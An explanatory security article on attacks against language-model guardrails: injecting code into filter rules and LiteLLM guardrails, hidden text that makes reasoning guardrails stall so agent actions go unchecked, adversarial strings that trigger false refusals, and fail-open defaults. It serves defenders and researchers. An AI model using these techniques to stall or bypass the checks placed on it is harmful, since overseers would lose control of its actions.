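If an attacker deletes the card-number pattern from the bank's chat filter, card numbers reach the language model. Customers still get quick answers and the filter looks healthy to anyone monitoring it, so this can go on until somebody compares the rules with an older copy.

In configuration injection, an attacker gets content into the rules or settings that a filter relies on. It has three main causes: rule files that can run programs, settings that the wrong users can change, and code that inserts a user's text into a rule without escaping special characters.

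### Rule files that run commands

Some filters execute parts of their rule files as code. Suppose a spam filter lets its rules include a formula, such as twice the number of links plus the number of words in capitals. The developer could write a small parser for these formulas, but it is quicker to pass them to the programming language's own evaluator. The evaluator will run any code it receives, so whoever writes a formula can run programs on the mail server.

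Apache SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, had a series of flaws that let rule files run system commands. Red Hat's *CVE-2020-1930* and *CVE-2020-1931* describe two of them, both in versions before 3.4.3, and compare them to an earlier one, CVE-2018-11805. With CVE-2020-1930, the commands could run with the same privileges as SpamAssassin's background service, so the damage depended partly on which privileges the administrator had given it. Attempts to exploit CVE-2020-1931 triggered warnings that made them easier to notice.

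SpamAssassin's developers recommended updating to version 3.4.4 to fix CVE-2020-1930. They told anyone who couldn't update to stop using third-party rules, avoid the tool that compiles rules in advance, and run the service without elevated privileges.

According to NVD's *CVE-2020-1946*, another such flaw remained in all versions before 3.4.5 and let a malicious rule file run commands "without any output or errors". An administrator who tested the new rules before using them might therefore have seen nothing wrong.

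OSV's *CVE-2020-1946* (2021) rates this flaw's severity at 9.8, on the assumption that the attack requires no action by the victim. That assumption is hard to reconcile with a flaw that works only if a malicious rule file gets onto the server. If an administrator's installation of the file counted as such an action, the score would be 8.8.

Updating SpamAssassin stops rules from running commands but doesn't make a stranger's rules safe. Red Hat's *CVE-2020-1946* warns that malicious rules could seriously disrupt email even without the flaw. For instance, a rule could use SpamAssassin's normal features to mark every message from a company's biggest customer as spam.

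### Guardrails written in Python

LiteLLM, an open-source LLM gateway, runs code from filter rules by design. It holds the access keys for the model providers, and every prompt and reply passes through it. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that about a third of the cloud environments in the security company Wiz's data contain LiteLLM.

LiteLLM's administrators can write a guardrail as a Python function that reads a text and returns a verdict. The function can make checks that a regex can't express, such as whether the digits of an account number add up correctly. But it runs on the same server as the gateway, so it needs a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks code from accessing files, the network and the gateway's secrets.

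LiteLLM had a sandbox for testing a guardrail on sample text, but it didn't apply the same restrictions when an administrator saved the guardrail for real use. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3478* (2026) explains that this flaw, CVE-2026-59821, let anyone allowed to create or update guardrails run any Python code inside the gateway and read its secrets. Operators who couldn't update LiteLLM could limit guardrail editing to trusted administrators and make sure the gateway had a master key, which is the administrator's password.

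The sandbox was also faulty. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2601* (2026) describes CVE-2026-40217, which let code sent to the guardrail tester escape the sandbox and run with the gateway's full privileges. In LiteLLM's default Docker image, a ready-to-run package of the software, the gateway had system administrator privileges.

LiteLLM's developers replaced their own sandbox with RestrictedPython, an existing one. The text of OSV's entry gives 1.83.11 as the first fixed version, but the entry links to 1.83.10 as the patched release. Solar Designer (2026, *X41 Advisory X41-2026-001*) replied to the original advisory on a security mailing list with precautions that included keeping the management interface off untrusted networks and running LiteLLM without administrator privileges.

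By default, only someone with an administrator's credentials could reach LiteLLM's guardrail tester, so attackers tried to guess them. Between 15 April and 24 May 2026, decoy systems recorded 569 requests to the tester, most with a guessed master key, according to Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code as Root*.

An older LiteLLM flaw involved a setting for rules that run on the model's replies. The setting contains the name of a function. According to DepScope, a site that collects bug reports from other databases, version 1.40.12 let someone who controlled the setting name a system function instead. That single line of configuration could make the gateway run commands whenever it processed a reply.

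### Settings that any user could change

CVE-2026-35029 was a missing permission check in the LiteLLM function that changes the gateway's configuration while it runs. Before version 1.83.0, this function checked that the caller had logged in but not that the caller was an administrator. In *Security Update*, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), who run LiteLLM, credit the security company Lakera with finding the flaw and stress that an attacker needed a valid key.

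Requiring a key is a weak barrier in a large company, where every programmer and every application that uses the gateway may have one. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026), someone with an ordinary key could read files on the server, replace an administrator's username and password, or make the gateway run their own code. The repaired function requires the administrator role. No setting could fix the problem in older versions, so operators who didn't update could only be careful about who got keys.

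The advisory doesn't mention guardrails, but the flaw almost certainly gave attackers access to them. An attacker who took over an administrator's account could edit the guardrails, and one who ran code inside the gateway could interfere with the program that applies them. Either way, someone whose prompts were being blocked by a guardrail could have switched it off for the whole company.

CVE-2026-59823, by contrast, let an attacker redirect the gateway's outgoing requests and so obtain the keys for model providers, according to *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026). Palmer describes no change to guardrail settings, but an attacker with a provider's key can send prompts straight to the provider, where the gateway's guardrails don't apply. The guardrails still protect other users, so this is a way around the filter rather than configuration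 injection.

| Flaw in LiteLLM | Who could exploit it | Consequence for guardrails | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-59821 | Anyone allowed to save guardrails | A guardrail could run any code | 1.82.0 |
| CVE-2026-35029 | Anyone with a valid key | Access through an administrator's account or the attacker's own code | 1.83.0 |
| CVE-2026-59823 | Any account holder | Stolen provider keys work without them | 1.83.9 |
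| CVE-2026-40217 | Administrators, by default | Code in the guardrail tester could take over the gateway | 1.83.10 |

Palmer gives 1.83.9 as the fixed version for CVE-2026-35029 too, but LiteLLM's developers give 1.83.0. Neither is a good choice for an operator today, because OSV's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026) describes a later flaw that also let users redirect requests and steal provider keys. The developers fixed that flaw in versions 1.88.6 and 1.96.2.

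The requirement for an administrator's credentials was much less of an obstacle than it seemed, because an attacker with an ordinary account could get them. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes an attack that combined three flaws to turn an ordinary account into an administrator's and then run code on the server. One flaw let users who could edit their own account details also change their role, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2600*. The last was the escape from the guardrail tester.

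### A user's text inside a rule

An attacker may also be able to change a rule without access to the configuration. Suppose an online marketplace wants to catch sellers who praise their own shops in reviews. For each seller, its filter builds a pattern from the shop's name and searches new reviews for matches.

A shop called "A.J. Books" causes a small error because a full stop in a regex matches any character, so the pattern also matches "AxJx Books". But a dishonest seller could choose a name whose punctuation makes the pattern match every review on the site, or none. The name could also make the pattern very slow to match or impossible to compile. The marketplace never meant to accept patterns from its sellers, whereas Red Hat's detector offered custom regexes as a feature.

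The fix is to escape the name, which means marking each special character so the engine treats it as an ordinary one. Most regex libraries have a function for this. If the filter only needs to find an exact name, a plain text search avoids the problem.

Settings files carry the same risk. If a program builds one by pasting in a customer's text, certain characters in that text may end the current setting and start a new one. A library that writes the file format correctly will escape those characters.

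Databases have had this problem for decades, under the name SQL injection. LiteLLM had a case in 2026, CVE-2026-42208. Another *Security Update* by Dholakia and Jaffer traces it to the code that verifies users' keys. The gateway pasted the key it received into the text of a database query. A caller without a valid key could send part of a query instead and read the gateway's database, and might also have been able to change it, according to DepScope. Versions 1.83.7 and later send the key to the database separately from the query, so the database never treats it as an instruction.

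CVE-2026-42208 was a flaw in a database query rather than a filter rule, but the mistake is the same. Pasted text can also be more dangerous than a missing permission check. Exploiting CVE-2026-35029 required a valid key, but CVE-2026-42208 was in the code that checks whether a key is valid, so anyone who could reach the gateway could try to exploit it.

### Aren't rule editors trusted already?

CVE-2026-59821 let LiteLLM administrators save guardrails containing any code. LiteLLM's developers gave the flaw a severity score of 2.1 ("low"), apparently because only administrators could exploit it. Such a flaw may seem unimportant because someone who is allowed to edit a firewall's rules can already switch the firewall off. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821* gives the flaw a score of 7.2 and rates it "important".

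The two scores use different versions of CVSS, but both are for an attacker who already has high privileges. LiteLLM's developers rated the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, but Red Hat rated all three as high because the attacker could run any Python code in the gateway.

Red Hat's rating is more convincing. A company might let its compliance officer decide which prompts to block but not want that person to have the keys to every model provider. The objection is stronger for a small firm where one person runs both the server and its guardrails, because the flaw gives that person no new access.

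It also assumes that only trusted people have the administrator's role. Wiz's researchers scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that about 295 (9.6%) accepted the default master key from LiteLLM's documentation or required no key. If an operator hadn't set up authentication, LiteLLM treated every caller as an administrator. Shriki reports that the developers fixed this behaviour together with CVE-2026-59821, but updating doesn't protect operators who keep using the default key.

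When several organisations share a gateway, some people may be trusted with only part of it. LiteLLM has a role for administrators who should manage only their own organisation's users. The flaw in the role field let such an administrator take control of the whole gateway, including all its users, keys and stored prompts, and OSV notes that this required no other flaw. A custom guardrail that can run any code creates a similar problem even if only one organisation uses it, because the gateway's process handles every organisation's traffic.

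An administrator who subscribes to a shared feed of spam rules lets its publisher change the filter with every update, and usually doesn't read the changes. SpamAssassin's developers advised using only update channels or files from trusted places. This advice protects against dishonest publishers, but not against an attacker who breaks into an honest publisher's systems.

On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's release pipeline published a malicious version, 1.107.0, through the project's official channels. In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, Wang (2026) traces the attack to an internal key that someone had placed in a public code repository in May. This exposure led to the theft of three access tokens for GitHub, which hosts the project's code. It was the second such incident of the year, after one in March.

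The malicious release was a software package, but a rule feed could fail in the same way. A digital signature on each update would show that nobody had altered it after signing. But an attacker who controls the signing system can give a malicious update a valid signature.

Rules copied from public repositories don't usually change afterward, so the administrator has to check them only once. Red Hat recommends inspecting third-party SpamAssassin rules before using them. This is realistic for a dozen rules but much harder for several hundred, and a reviewer who doesn't know that a certain rule can run commands may overlook it.

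The risk from a copied rule depends on what the rule format can do. A copied list of regexes can block the wrong messages, miss ones it should block, or stall the filter. It can do worse only if the regex engine has a bug like those in Ruby's. A copied Python guardrail can do anything its sandbox allows, so an administrator should review it as carefully as any other program from a stranger.

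## What changes when the guardrail is a language model?

A language model guardrail can spend minutes on one text, even though it has no regex to backtrack through, because the amount it writes before giving a verdict isn't fixed in advance. An attacker can also make it block harmless requests without slowing it down.

### Reading is quick, writing is slow

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model can read many tokens of a prompt at once, but it writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. The time for one check is roughly

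T = a × (tokens read) + b × (tokens written)

where b is much larger than a.

*RealGuard* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed two guardrails of the same size. Llama Guard 3, which writes little more than "safe" or "unsafe", produced about 3 tokens per text and took 29 milliseconds. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before the verdict, produced 285 tokens and took 792 milliseconds. Each extra token added about 2.7 milliseconds. A similar comparison in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) works out at about 15 milliseconds per token, so the delay depends heavily on how the operator runs the model. At that slower rate, a guardrail takes two and a half minutes to write 10,000 tokens.

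The delay also depends on the number of model calls. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured how much time guardrails added to a robot's safe tasks. A guardrail made only of rules added almost no time, and those that called one fine-tuned model per check added between 0.12 and 0.6 seconds. Designs with several steps of LLM reasoning or debate added between 7.6 and 22.8 seconds.

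Operators put up with written reasoning because it makes verdicts more accurate. On the tests that Sai and colleagues used, GuardReasoner had an F1 score of 83.8 and Llama Guard 3 had 75.6. (F1 combines the share of harmful content a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.)

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* calls a guardrail "a tax on every request". It timed each model on 450 prompts from standard test sets, one at a time, so its figures don't include queueing delays or the effect of prompts designed to slow a guardrail down.

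An operator can limit the reading time by refusing long texts. This does little to limit the writing time, because a short text can set off a long analysis, much as a few dozen letters can keep a backtracking regex engine busy for months. A language model can't run for months, since it has to stop when it reaches its output limit or fills its context window, but it may write tens of thousands of tokens before then.

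### A classifier that returns one score

A trained classifier uses about the same amount of computation on every text of a given length. It returns only a label or a score, so no text can make its output longer.

A language model can work in nearly the same way if its developers restrict it to a one-word verdict. In autumn 2026 several companies also began selling "decision models", which score the possible answers to a question. *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) describes Microsoft's version as a model that neither writes nor reasons. Red Hat took an interest in decision models as guardrails. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) compares Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe, with Red Hat's own guardrails on performance, cost and delay.

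If the model outputs a score, somebody has to choose the threshold above which the filter blocks a message. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) finds that people often leave it at the default of 0.5 without checking whether that suits their task. In a guardrail, too low a threshold blocks legitimate users, and too high a threshold lets harmful content through.

### One slow check in a shared queue

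Suppose several applications share a guardrail that checks one message at a time. Each check takes 0.1 seconds, so the guardrail can handle 10 messages a second. If only 5 arrive each second, hardly anybody waits.

Then one message takes 60 seconds to check, and 300 more join the queue in the meantime. After that, the guardrail clears 10 messages a second while 5 new ones arrive, so the queue shrinks by 5 a second and takes another minute to disappear. During those two minutes, the slow message delays 600 others. The first waits a minute and the last hardly at all, for an average of 30 seconds and a total of five hours.

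The damage depends on how busy the guardrail was beforehand. If a slow check lasts S seconds, messages arrive at a rate λ and the guardrail can handle a rate μ, the delays last

S × μ / (μ − λ)

seconds in total. With 9 messages arriving per second instead of 5, the same slow check causes ten minutes of delays and holds up 5,400 messages. An operator who saves money by running the guardrail close to capacity makes this attack much more effective.

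Extra capacity helps up to a point. If 20 messages arrive each second and a slow check ties up one of four copies of the guardrail, the other three can still handle 30 messages a second, so no lasting queue forms. Four slow checks at once block all four copies, as with the four workers in Red Hat's detector. Real LLM servers usually process many requests together on one processor, so a slow check may take up only part of the server's capacity.

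### Guardrails that write 60 times as much

*From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) showed that an outsider can cause such slow checks. It studied guardrails for AI agents, which are language models that act by themselves, for instance by browsing websites or writing and running code. An agent may have to wait for the guardrail's approval before every action.

The attack texts were developed on one open-source guardrail model and tested on eight models, including that one. The guardrails wrote 13 to 63 times as much as they normally would, and some repeated the same analysis more than ten times. Six earlier methods for slowing language models, tried on one of the eight, lengthened its reasoning by a factor of at most 1.2, compared with 27.7 for the new texts. The earlier methods were designed for general-purpose models, and a guardrail is harder to distract because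 it has only one task. Two of the six were partial reconstructions because their inventors hadn't released the code.

The three commercial models in the test were Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. All were small, and two were already old at the time, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current models. They may be better evidence about guardrails, because an operator who has to check every action has good reason to choose a small, cheap model.

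The researchers also attacked four kinds of working agents, in test deployments of their own.

| Agents | Measure | Average increase | Highest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Delay | 27.6 times | 131 times |
| Several agents working together | Delay | 10.3 times in the worst-affected setting | 148 times |
| Programming | Tokens | 25.9 times in the worst-affected setting | 36 times |
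| Controlling a desktop computer | Delay | 14.4 times | – |

The figure of 148 is an extreme case, from a single check that took over 12 minutes instead of about 5 seconds. In the least affected setting, the average delay for the same group of agents grew by a factor of only 1.6. The effect also varied by subject, with the guardrail writing on average 12.3 times as much on healthcare tasks but only 1.3 times as much on legal tasks.

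The desktop result needs a larger caveat because the guardrail resisted the texts until the researchers also made it continue past its usual stopping point. Its developers had trained it to give a brief analysis and stop. An attacker who controls only the text it reads may not be able to make it continue, so the training seems to have worked as a defence.

One experiment closely resembled the queue above. Four agents shared a guardrail that took their requests in turn, and one agent received a hostile text. That agent used more than 12 minutes of the guardrail's time. Throughput fell by 23.3%, and the other agents waited between 113 and 146 seconds.

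### Three fixes that fell short

Zhou and colleagues considered three defences and found problems with all of them.

They first filtered the guardrail's input with a small classifier that many operators use to detect hidden instructions. It rated the hostile texts less than 0.1% likely to be attacks. But its developers had trained it to recognize a different kind of attack, and nobody has shown that a classifier trained on these texts would fail too.

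The second defence, using a stronger model, was unreliable. The researchers report that better reasoners produced even longer analyses because they follow instructions more faithfully, but the slowdown was not always greater with a stronger model. In the web-browsing test, the delay grew by 27.6 times with GPT-4o-mini but only 6.9 times with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

The third was a limit on how many tokens the guardrail may generate. Zhou and colleagues object that if the guardrail reaches the limit, it has not produced a verdict, so the system must either allow the action unchecked or block it. Both choices had drawbacks in their web-browsing test.

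This is right about the request that hits the limit, but it underestimates how much the limit helps everyone else. In the experiments with cooperating agents, the longest answers ran to about 82,000 tokens, where the existing limit stopped them. That was 116 times the normal length, so an ordinary answer must have been about 700 tokens. A limit of 2,000 tokens would probably have left room for most ordinary answers and made the longest ones 40 times shorter. In the queueing example, a check that takes 1.5 seconds instead of 60 holds up seven or eight messages instead of 300.

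### Guardrails with a fixed budget

Other developers have built guardrails whose cost has a ceiling by design, mostly to save time and money on ordinary traffic.

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that Uber uses as a guardrail for its customer-facing agents. The model writes a single token, meaning "allow" or "block". About 93% of its input is instructions that are the same for every request, so the server processes them once and reuses the result. The system rejects prompts longer than 4,096 tokens, which make up 2.1% of Uber's traffic, before they reach the expensive processors.

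In a test on one processor, as the load rose from 5 to 50 requests a second, the median check time rose from 19 to 25 milliseconds and the 99th percentile from 77 to 104 milliseconds. The test did not include hostile texts, but the work per check is limited for those too, because no text can make this guardrail read more than 4,096 tokens or write more than one.

The model Uber's engineers chose let through 15% of a set of adversarial prompts, while a slower model they tried let through 7%. The slower model took 150 milliseconds instead of 95, which was over their limit, and it blocked slightly more legitimate requests.

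Hidden reasoning is meant to be as accurate as written reasoning without the model having to write out its steps. The model feeds its internal state back into itself for a few steps and then gives its verdict. CoLaGuard, the guardrail that Sai and colleagues built, always uses six steps.

| Guardrail | What comes before the verdict | Tokens per check | Time per check | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
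| Llama Guard 3 | Nothing | 3.7 | 111 ms | 75.6 |
| CoLaGuard | Six hidden steps | 12.9 | 342 ms | 83.8 |
| GuardReasoner | Written reasoning | 289.4 | 4,408 ms | 83.8 |

CoLaGuard was as accurate as GuardReasoner in about a thirteenth of the time. RealGuard, by Liu and colleagues, varies the number of hidden steps with the text, up to a maximum. In one test, it was slightly more accurate than GuardReasoner and took 57 milliseconds per text, compared with GuardReasoner's 792.

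However, nobody can read hidden reasoning, and Sai and colleagues warn that this may make biases from the training data harder to detect. RealGuard has a second, smaller model that writes an explanation when an auditor asks for one, so explanations don't delay verdicts. ThinkGuard, an older design, gives its verdict after 38 milliseconds and then spends about a second and a half explaining it. An operator can skip that explanation, but reasoning that comes after the verdict can't improve the verdict, and ThinkGuard was less accurate than either GuardReasoner or RealGuard.

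Neither hidden-reasoning study tested texts written to slow a guardrail down. This matters little for delay, because the ceiling on delay doesn't depend on the text. Sai and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether such guardrails stay accurate when an attacker adapts to them.

### Denial of service by false alarm

Limiting a guardrail's running time doesn't stop an attacker who makes it give the wrong verdict quickly. This attack exploits false alarms, in which the filter blocks something harmless, whereas jailbreaks exploit the filter's failure to catch harmful content.

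Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, first described this attack on language models in October 2024. Their short text made Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of requests, according to tianpan.co. The newest of the three Llama Guard versions they tested was the most vulnerable, so Meta had apparently worked on catching harmful content rather than avoiding false alarms.

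The attack was much weaker on GPT-4o, where it made the model refuse at most about 16% of requests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning makes a model less sensitive to meaningless text. The difference could also arise because they had full access to Llama Guard's internals but could only send queries to GPT-4o, or because GPT-4o is a chat model that refuses requests itself, not a separate filter. When they attacked Llama Guard 3 without using its internals, the success rate fell by about 18 percentage points on average but remained far above the rate for GPT-4o.

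In tests, two defenses from research on jailbreaks made the attack less successful but ruined the filter. Even with no attack under way, the filter then caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones.

The attacker's main obstacle is getting the text into other people's requests, because adding it only to their own messages blocks only themselves. In the 2024 scenario, the attacker had to tamper with the victim's software or trick the victim into using a doctored template, and the victim could end the attack by finding and deleting the text. An attacker with that much access could often do worse, although repeated refusals are harder to recognize as an attack than a crash.

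### Documents, images and a test string

Later studies looked for ways around that obstacle. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) examines systems that search a collection of documents before they answer. It shows that content in the collection can make the system refuse chosen questions from anyone who asks them, without the attacker touching the users' software.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) extends the attack to guardrails that check images along with text. Someone who unknowingly includes an altered but harmless-looking picture in a request gets a refusal. The study calls this "logical" denial of service, since the attack triggers the filter's rules instead of using up its processor time. It also warns that frustrated users may switch the filter off, which would help anyone who wanted to send harmful content.

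Anthropic documented a test string that always makes its Claude models refuse, so developers could check how their software handles a refusal. On the website Hacking the Cloud, Frichette pointed out that anyone who could get this string into an application's conversation could make the application refuse. He didn't consider this a vulnerability in Claude itself, and he lists the technique as seen in the wild. He has since marked the page as historical.

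A single false alarm of this kind can lead to repeated refusals, because a chat application normally sends the earlier conversation, including the text that caused the refusal, with each new message. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the message that triggered the refusal, or clear the conversation, because otherwise the refusals continue. If an application doesn't do this, one hostile text blocks the user until somebody starts a new conversation.

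*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) argues that the share of harmless requests a guardrail blocks should be treated as a measure of availability, not as a minor usability issue. It adds that a rate near zero on ordinary photographs is poor evidence that guardrails rarely block harmless requests in real use.

Monitoring for slow responses won't reveal these attacks, because the filter answers on time. The share of requests it blocks is more informative. Uber records that share for each of its agents, and Zhang and colleagues advise users who see many failed requests to inspect by hand what their software is sending. Pal and colleagues caution that a block rate doesn't show how many blocks were mistakes. To find that out, somebody has to read a sample of the blocked messages.

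## What should happen to requests when the guardrail fails?

When a guardrail stalls, crashes or times out, the system has to handle the request without a verdict. It can fail open, which keeps the service running without protection, or fail closed, which causes an outage for everyone whose requests pass through the guardrail.

The better choice depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a share p of requests are harmful ones that the guardrail would have caught, each doing h dollars of damage if it gets through, and that refusing a harmless request costs c dollars. Failing open is cheaper when

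p × h < (1 − p) × c

If one request in 10,000 is harmful and a refusal costs 10 cents in lost business, failing open pays as long as a harmful request does less than about $1,000 of damage. But this assumes the guardrail failed by accident. An attacker who can stall a fail-open guardrail will send harmful requests while it is down, and if those make up a tenth of the traffic, the threshold drops to 90 cents.

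### When a limit cuts a check short

Limiting a guardrail's time, matching steps or tokens frees it for the next request but leaves the request that hit the limit unclassified. The only evidence the check provides about that request is that it hit the limit, which is mildly suspicious because ordinary texts rarely do so when the limit is well chosen.

The same question arises when a request exceeds a size limit. *ext auth server*, by the software company Solo.io, describes a gateway that holds each request in memory while an outside service decides whether to authorise it. The gateway refuses any request longer than the limit, 4 kilobytes by default, without checking it, even if the operator has chosen to fail open on errors. The operator can instead have the gateway send only the first part of the request to the service, but the rest then goes unchecked.

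Programmers can also make a system fail open without realizing it. Suppose a program starts with the result "not flagged" and changes it only if the guardrail reports a problem. If the guardrail crashes, the result is still "not flagged", and the program treats the text as safe.

OpenAI's *Quickstart* describes a library that does something similar by default. If a check can't run, for instance because the settings name an invalid model, the library returns the same "not triggered" value as for a safe text. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe mode", but one misspelled model name could switch off a check for every request. A stricter mode raises an error instead. Mend's *error handling* describes a library that also continues by default but marks the result as "execution failed", so an application can tell a failed check from a passed one.

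Code that calls a guardrail should therefore handle three results (allow, block and no verdict) and treat anything it doesn't recognize as no verdict. The LLM gateway LiteLLM does this with Cygnal, a commercial guardrail that returns a score. According to LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, the gateway accepts only a number from 0 to 1 and counts everything else as a failed check, including a missing score and the special value NaN ("not a number"). Comparing NaN with a threshold gives "false", so a program that blocked only scores of at least 0.5 would let the text through.

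People who read logs can make the same mistake. API7, which makes an AI gateway, warns that its guardrails don't check uploaded files and that the guardrail fields in its logs of these uploads stay empty. An auditor might take the empty fields to mean that the guardrail found nothing.

### Ten shopping tasks

Zhou and colleagues tried both policies on a web-browsing agent. They built a ten-page online shop and gave the agent ten tasks, such as searching for products and checking out. A guardrail rated each action before the agent took it. In the attack, the shop's pages contained hidden text that made the guardrail generate much longer output than usual.

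| Condition | Tasks completed | Timeouts | Guardrail time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 0 | 1.3 seconds |
| Attack, no timeout policy | 4 of 10 | 5 | 35.3 seconds |
| Attack, allow after 30 seconds | 6 of 10 | 17 | 22.3 seconds |
| Attack, block after 30 seconds | 3 of 10 | 34 | 57.5 seconds |

Ten tasks are too few to rank the policies by success. If the runs were independent and the policy made no difference, a gap as large as six versus three would still occur more than a third of the time. Steps in the last condition averaged 57.5 seconds, so the 30-second limit can't have covered everything the guardrail did in a step.

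The effect on individual actions is clearer. When a timeout meant block, the system refused 34 of the agent's 55 actions.

The agent completed more tasks under the allow policy than without any attack. Zhou and colleagues explain that the hostile text also caused false alarms, which the agent avoided when the guardrail timed out. That could account for the difference between six and four, but the difference between six and five may well be luck.

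Success here means only that the agent finished its task. Under the allow policy, it completed the checkout in 11 steps, 10 of which timed out, entering payment details and submitting the order without a review. The tasks were harmless, so the experiment doesn't show how many harmful actions would have got through. In a separate test with several cooperating agents, a guardrail that had used up its token budget passed malicious content it would normally block. Elsewhere in the paper, though, Zhou and colleagues call this kind of bypass only a "plausible consequence" of failing open.

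An attacker who makes the guardrail time out gains something under either policy, but the gains differ. If a timeout means block, a hostile page stops agents from using that shop, though the customer can still buy the item by hand or somewhere else. If it means allow, the attacker may get a payment that nobody checked. For a shopping agent, blocking seems clearly the smaller loss.

### Defaults in real systems

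When a regex hits its match limit, the web application firewall ModSecurity may let the request through or refuse it. The rule containing the regex counts as not matching, which is how the Core Rule Set's flaw of July 2026 let harmful commands through. But according to ModSecurity's changelog, the rule also sets a flag, and another rule can refuse any request that has the flag. A 2017 discussion on GitHub quotes such a rule from the firewall's configuration file. The forum question *modsecurity maximum post limits pcre limit errors* includes a server log from 2013 in which the firewall hit the limit on a site's administration page and refused the request. In these examples, refusal depends on an extra rule that an operator could easily delete. The examples all come from ModSecurity 2, so operators of version 3 should test how their own installation handles the limit.

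Envoy is a proxy, a program that passes web requests on to the servers behind it. It can have an outside service decide whether to admit each request, and Envoy's *External Authorization* sets a default limit of 200 milliseconds for the service's response. If the service is unavailable, Envoy rejects the request unless the operator has set it to fail open, in which case Envoy admits the request and counts the error.

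A past flaw in Envoy shows the danger of changing that default. GitHub's *External authentication can be bypassed by downstream connections that use PROXY protocol* describes how clients could make Envoy send the service an invalid query. If the proxy was set to fail open, the resulting error let them in without authentication.

Defaults vary more among guardrails for language models. LiteLLM's *Generic Guardrail API* describes a general connection for outside guardrails, which the guardrail vendor Fiddler uses. LiteLLM also has separate connections for Cygnal and for Palo Alto Networks' guardrail (LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS*). Cisco's *Fail modes* covers DefenseClaw, a guardrail for AI agents.

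| Guardrail | What goes wrong | Default |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, general connection | Any error | Block |
| LiteLLM with Cygnal | Error, 30-second timeout or unusable score | Allow |
| LiteLLM with Prisma AIRS | Service unavailable | Block |
| Fiddler | Server unreachable | Block |
| Fiddler | Internal check fails or times out | Allow |
| Cisco DefenseClaw | Malformed response or unreachable gateway | Allow |

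An operator who connects two guardrails to LiteLLM could therefore have one that fails closed and one that fails open without having chosen either. For its general connection, LiteLLM warns that failing open on every error is "a complete bypass" and recommends it only to operators who value availability over security. LiteLLM logs each bypass at the "critical" level so that operators can set an alarm for it.

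Some of these products let the operator choose a policy for each type of failure. With Prisma AIRS, the operator can allow requests while the guardrail service is unavailable, but configuration errors always cause requests to be blocked. This makes sense because an outage usually ends by itself, whereas allowing requests during a configuration error could leave them unchecked until somebody noticed the error.

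Users can also cause some failures more easily than others. LiteLLM's general connection has a setting that fails open only when the guardrail is unreachable. Users can't normally break the network between two servers, but LiteLLM counts a timeout as unreachable, so a user can make it fail open by sending a text that is slow to check. Fiddler's defaults seem backwards for the same reason. They block requests when the server is unreachable and allow them when an internal check times out, although an outsider can probably cause a timeout more easily than an outage.

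It is unclear whether the FMS Guardrails Orchestrator, the program that calls Red Hat's regex detector, blocks requests or lets them through by default when a detector fails. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-15154 guardrails-detectors* (2026) mentions a fail-open or fail-closed configuration, but Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with FMS Guardrails* lists no such setting and states no default. An operator can find out by stopping a detector on a test system and sending a request. The product also counts checks that produced no meaningful result, so an alarm on that count would reveal a failing detector under either policy. Red Hat now calls this orchestrator "legacy" and recommends NeMo Guardrails.

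### Between open and closed

When a check returns no verdict, a system can run it again instead of allowing or refusing the request. LiteLLM can resend a check up to five times after a timeout or a lost connection. Retrying helps if the connection dropped by accident, but a text written to slow the check will slow it every time. With a 5-second timeout and five retries, one request can take 30 seconds.

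A lightweight fallback filter is usually a better second attempt. Operators can chain filters with LiteLLM's *Policy Flow Builder*, although its example starts with a fast filter and escalates to a stricter one. A fallback for timeouts needs the opposite order, such as a reasoning model followed by a small classifier. Judging by the accuracy of GuardReasoner and Llama Guard 3, falling back from written reasoning to a quick verdict would lose some accuracy but keep most of the protection.

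An attacker who can stall the main guardrail can choose when the fallback takes over, so under attack the system is only as safe as the fallback. The fallback also has to handle all the traffic if the main guardrail goes down, and it shouldn't share the part that failed, such as a regex step.

For AI agents, the system can block only high-risk actions while the guardrail is down. The shopping agent could keep searching and comparing prices but not pay. The guardrail in that experiment rated actions as safe, low-risk or high-risk, but it can't rate them once it has timed out, so the operator needs a fixed list of risky actions that ordinary code can enforce. This works well for payments and deletions, but less well for an agent that can run any command on a computer, because almost every action could be high-risk and a series of harmless-looking steps can also do damage. For instance, an agent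 might read a customer's file and later include its contents in a web search.

If each customer has separate capacity, failing closed cuts off only the customer who sent the hostile text. But capacity that one customer isn't using is wasted, even when another needs it. Suppose a guardrail can check 10 messages a second, split equally among ten customers, so each gets one check a second. A customer who sends 3 messages a second for a minute ends up with a queue of 120, even if the other nine send nothing. Separate capacity also doesn't help if all the customers' agents read the same hostile web page, or if an attacker can open unlimited free accounts.

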